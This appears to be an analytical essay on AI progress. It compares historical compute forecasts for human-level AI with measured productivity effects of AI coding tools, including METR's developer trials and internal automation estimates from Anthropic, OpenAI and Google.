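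Thompson and colleagues attribute 49% to 94% of the variation in performance to computing power, including 88% in chess. I expect those shares are too high, because programs and computers improved over the same years and a statistical analysis can't easily separate their effects. The paper cites a study that found a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov first lost a match to a computer in 1997, to IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second.

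Steady gains can still be valuable. Weather forecasts are worth about $31.5 billion a year to the American economy, by one estimate the paper uses, so making them a tenth of a degree more accurate may justify spending a lot on computing. But sometimes the job also gets harder. With unchanged computing, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year because the easier wells were running out. Each tenfold increase in computing added 43 points, so the company had to slightly more than double its computing every year to keep the rate level.

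### Dates for human-level AI

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second. He extended the trend in the price of computing and concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. About a decade later, he compared the retina, whose work engineers could roughly imitate, with the far larger brain and raised his estimate to 100 trillion. He expected cheap machines to have enough power in the 2020s.

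The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 20,000 trillion calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020, and he predicted human-level AI for 2029.

These dates depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Computing per dollar has doubled about every 20 months, so multiplying the estimate by ten delays the date by about five and a half years. Kurzweil's figure is 2,000 times Moravec's first one, which delays the date by about 18 years.

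At the price of AMD's newest rack, $1,000 buys 520 to 580 trillion 4-bit calculations a second. This is about five times Moravec's second estimate but only a 36th of Kurzweil's, even though 4-bit calculations are the cheapest kind. Kurzweil's hardware forecast has therefore failed, but his date for human-level AI looks much better than it did ten years ago. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. (Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews.) In October 2026 OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs.

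Supercomputers passed 10 trillion calculations a second years before Moravec's 2010 date, but the intelligence he predicted had not arrived by then. The present wave of AI only began with AlexNet in 2012. His later date, the 2020s, was close to when AI took on a large share of skilled intellectual work. But he had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, and today's models also needed better methods and enormous training runs in data centers. The hardware trend was a fair guide to the decade in which strong AI became possible, but it didn't show what such AI would be good at first, or that it would still trail people at some kinds of work.

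### Trials with programmers

Programmers were among the first heavy users of this AI. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes two early results on how much it helped them. In one trial, developers with an AI assistant wrote a small web server 55.8% faster. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most.

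By contrast, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR ran the trial in the first half of 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

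The best models of that time had a time horizon of about an hour, but METR bases that measure on how long tasks take people new to the code, whereas the developers in the trial were experienced maintainers. The trial also covered large, mature projects with high standards, where plausible code may still need a lot of correction. The result now mainly describes early 2025, but the 39-point gap between the speedup developers believed they had gained and the measured result remains a reason to distrust people's own estimates.

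METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, using newer tools. METR (2026) reported the results in February as changes in how long tasks took.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
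| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results is clearly different from zero. METR doesn't trust them either, because the developers who expected the most from AI were often missing. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily report how long the first task had taken.

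Most of these problems would make the measured benefit too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger benefits in the remaining data. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and about 25% for the developer who gained most. If the missing tasks resembled the most promising ones in the data, the true average would still be modest. But developers presumably withheld the tasks where they expected the largest savings, so the missing tasks may be quite different.

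METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially. That seems likely, although the trial is only weak evidence of the size of the speedup. METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method, using 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code in January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and these estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. The researcher who did the analysis considers this an upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

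There are two reasons for that. People use AI for things they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand, so some of the hours counted as saved would never have been spent. And the savings apply only to the tasks where people used the tool. If those tasks would have filled 40% of a week, doing them 13 times as fast shortens the week's work by 37%, which makes the person about 1.6 times as productive.

In a survey METR ran in spring 2026, 349 technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed, but a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. These are again the workers' own estimates, but even they reported a much smaller gain in value than in speed.

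### What lines of code leave out

The figures from inside Anthropic are far larger. Claude's share of the code was over 90% in September 2026. According to the securities filing that Infobae reported on, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. If that is right, and METR is right that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, code per engineer rose more than 45-fold while the pace of model improvement, which the code was meant to serve, about doubled.

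A line count doesn't distinguish a necessary program from a throwaway script. A long solution counts for more than a short one, and an engineer who improves a program by deleting a thousand lines may seem to have done nothing. The share of code that Claude wrote also doesn't show who chose the problem, noticed that the first attempt was wrong or decided that the code was safe to use. When code takes almost no effort to write, people will produce more of it, including code that wasn't worth writing before.

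Anthropic has published a more direct measure of AI's share of the work, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The estimate weights tasks by how long a person would need to do them, but Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. Even so, it is a useful correction to the 90% figure, which covers only code.

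The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sees software as a precedent for what happens when AI takes over a measurable task. A year earlier, people had expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code, as it now does for many teams. In his view, these teams deliver software moderately faster, but the benefits for users remain unclear, and there are new problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout. He expects people to keep the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over. This resembles David's account of electric motors, except that David's factories eventually reorganised. Narayanan's evidence covers about a year, which is much too short to rule out a similar reorganisation in software.

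### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, includes a measure that is closer to a time horizon for real work. OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished tasks researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. The success rates below are the ones The Rundown AI reports. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

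| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth in the odds | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold | 4.6 months |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold | 3.8 months |

At the latest rate of improvement on METR's tasks, an AI's odds of succeeding at a fixed task double about every 4.4 months. OpenAI's agents improved on real tasks at about the same rate, but from a much lower level. The match may be partly luck, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may simply have learned which tasks to give the agents.

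The results were also very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Researchers complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment. Nevertheless, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would have given up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents. Taken literally, this means agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. That figure is based on opinions about a hypothetical trade, but it is much closer to the modest estimates than to a 45-fold increase in code.

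Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of it.

Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. For the same models at 80% success, he found that benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as internal ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 when the internal horizons are compared with the best benchmark performance on 1 September, which he puts at 26.7 hours. The internal horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

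OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of Naam's figure. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure. The gap is smaller at 50%, where the best public models reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks, about 12 times the October horizon.

Critics have objected that Epoch AI's index is a poor basis for estimating horizons, which is a good reason to doubt the ratios of 133 and 177. METR measured 27 hours at 50% success, and its 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, so the best models should manage roughly five to seven hours at 80%. Replacing 26.7 hours with that range gives ratios of about 22 to 34 for OpenAI and 30 to 45 for Google. These are close to the 33 and 41 that Naam gets by matching models, so the objection does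 little to weaken his smaller ratios.

Another objection is that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that the data can't provide, or forget to give the agent access to a file. Such failures shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With the slope METR's data imply for GPT-5, the impossible tasks would divide the 80% horizon by 5.5, but the 50% horizon by only 1.6. If 20% of tasks were impossible, an imperfect model couldn't have an 80% horizon.

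The 15% is only an example, but it would explain why the gap is so much wider at 80% success than at 50%. After correcting for it, real tasks are still about six times behind the benchmark at 80% success and eight times behind at 50%, a lag of nine to eleven months at METR's newest rate. A fair test would give the same tasks to people, who would also fail the impossible ones.

Naam also lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this, because the company hasn't published comparable data and redacted much of METR's evidence. Even if Anthropic is far ahead, that wouldn't affect the ratios for OpenAI's and Google's own models.

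His finding that real work is much harder for AI than benchmark tasks therefore seems right, although 33-fold probably exaggerates the difference in ability. His claim that AI also improves much more slowly on real work is weaker. It relies on four months of change in the 80% horizon, which at 12 minutes depends mostly on failures at short tasks. The odds of success on longer tasks, measured over seven months, grew about as fast as METR's trend.

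### Work that is hard to check

Impossible tasks and missing files can't account for everything, because models also do worse on work that METR set up itself. Kinniment and colleagues included open-ended AI research tasks in their November 2026 tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models had to design new tests of AI and that METR's researchers, who scored them, considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at judging the quality of philosophical arguments.

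This is probably because developers train them by reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the result. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing, and experts may still disagree, so a developer can't give a model millions of attempts at a task like that. Much of a senior programmer's work is similar, such as deciding which features to build or how to organise a program that others will maintain for years.

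Models are getting better at these tasks too. METR rated the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Nobody can yet give a doubling time for work that is hard to verify, and Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends in such work to remain difficult to establish.
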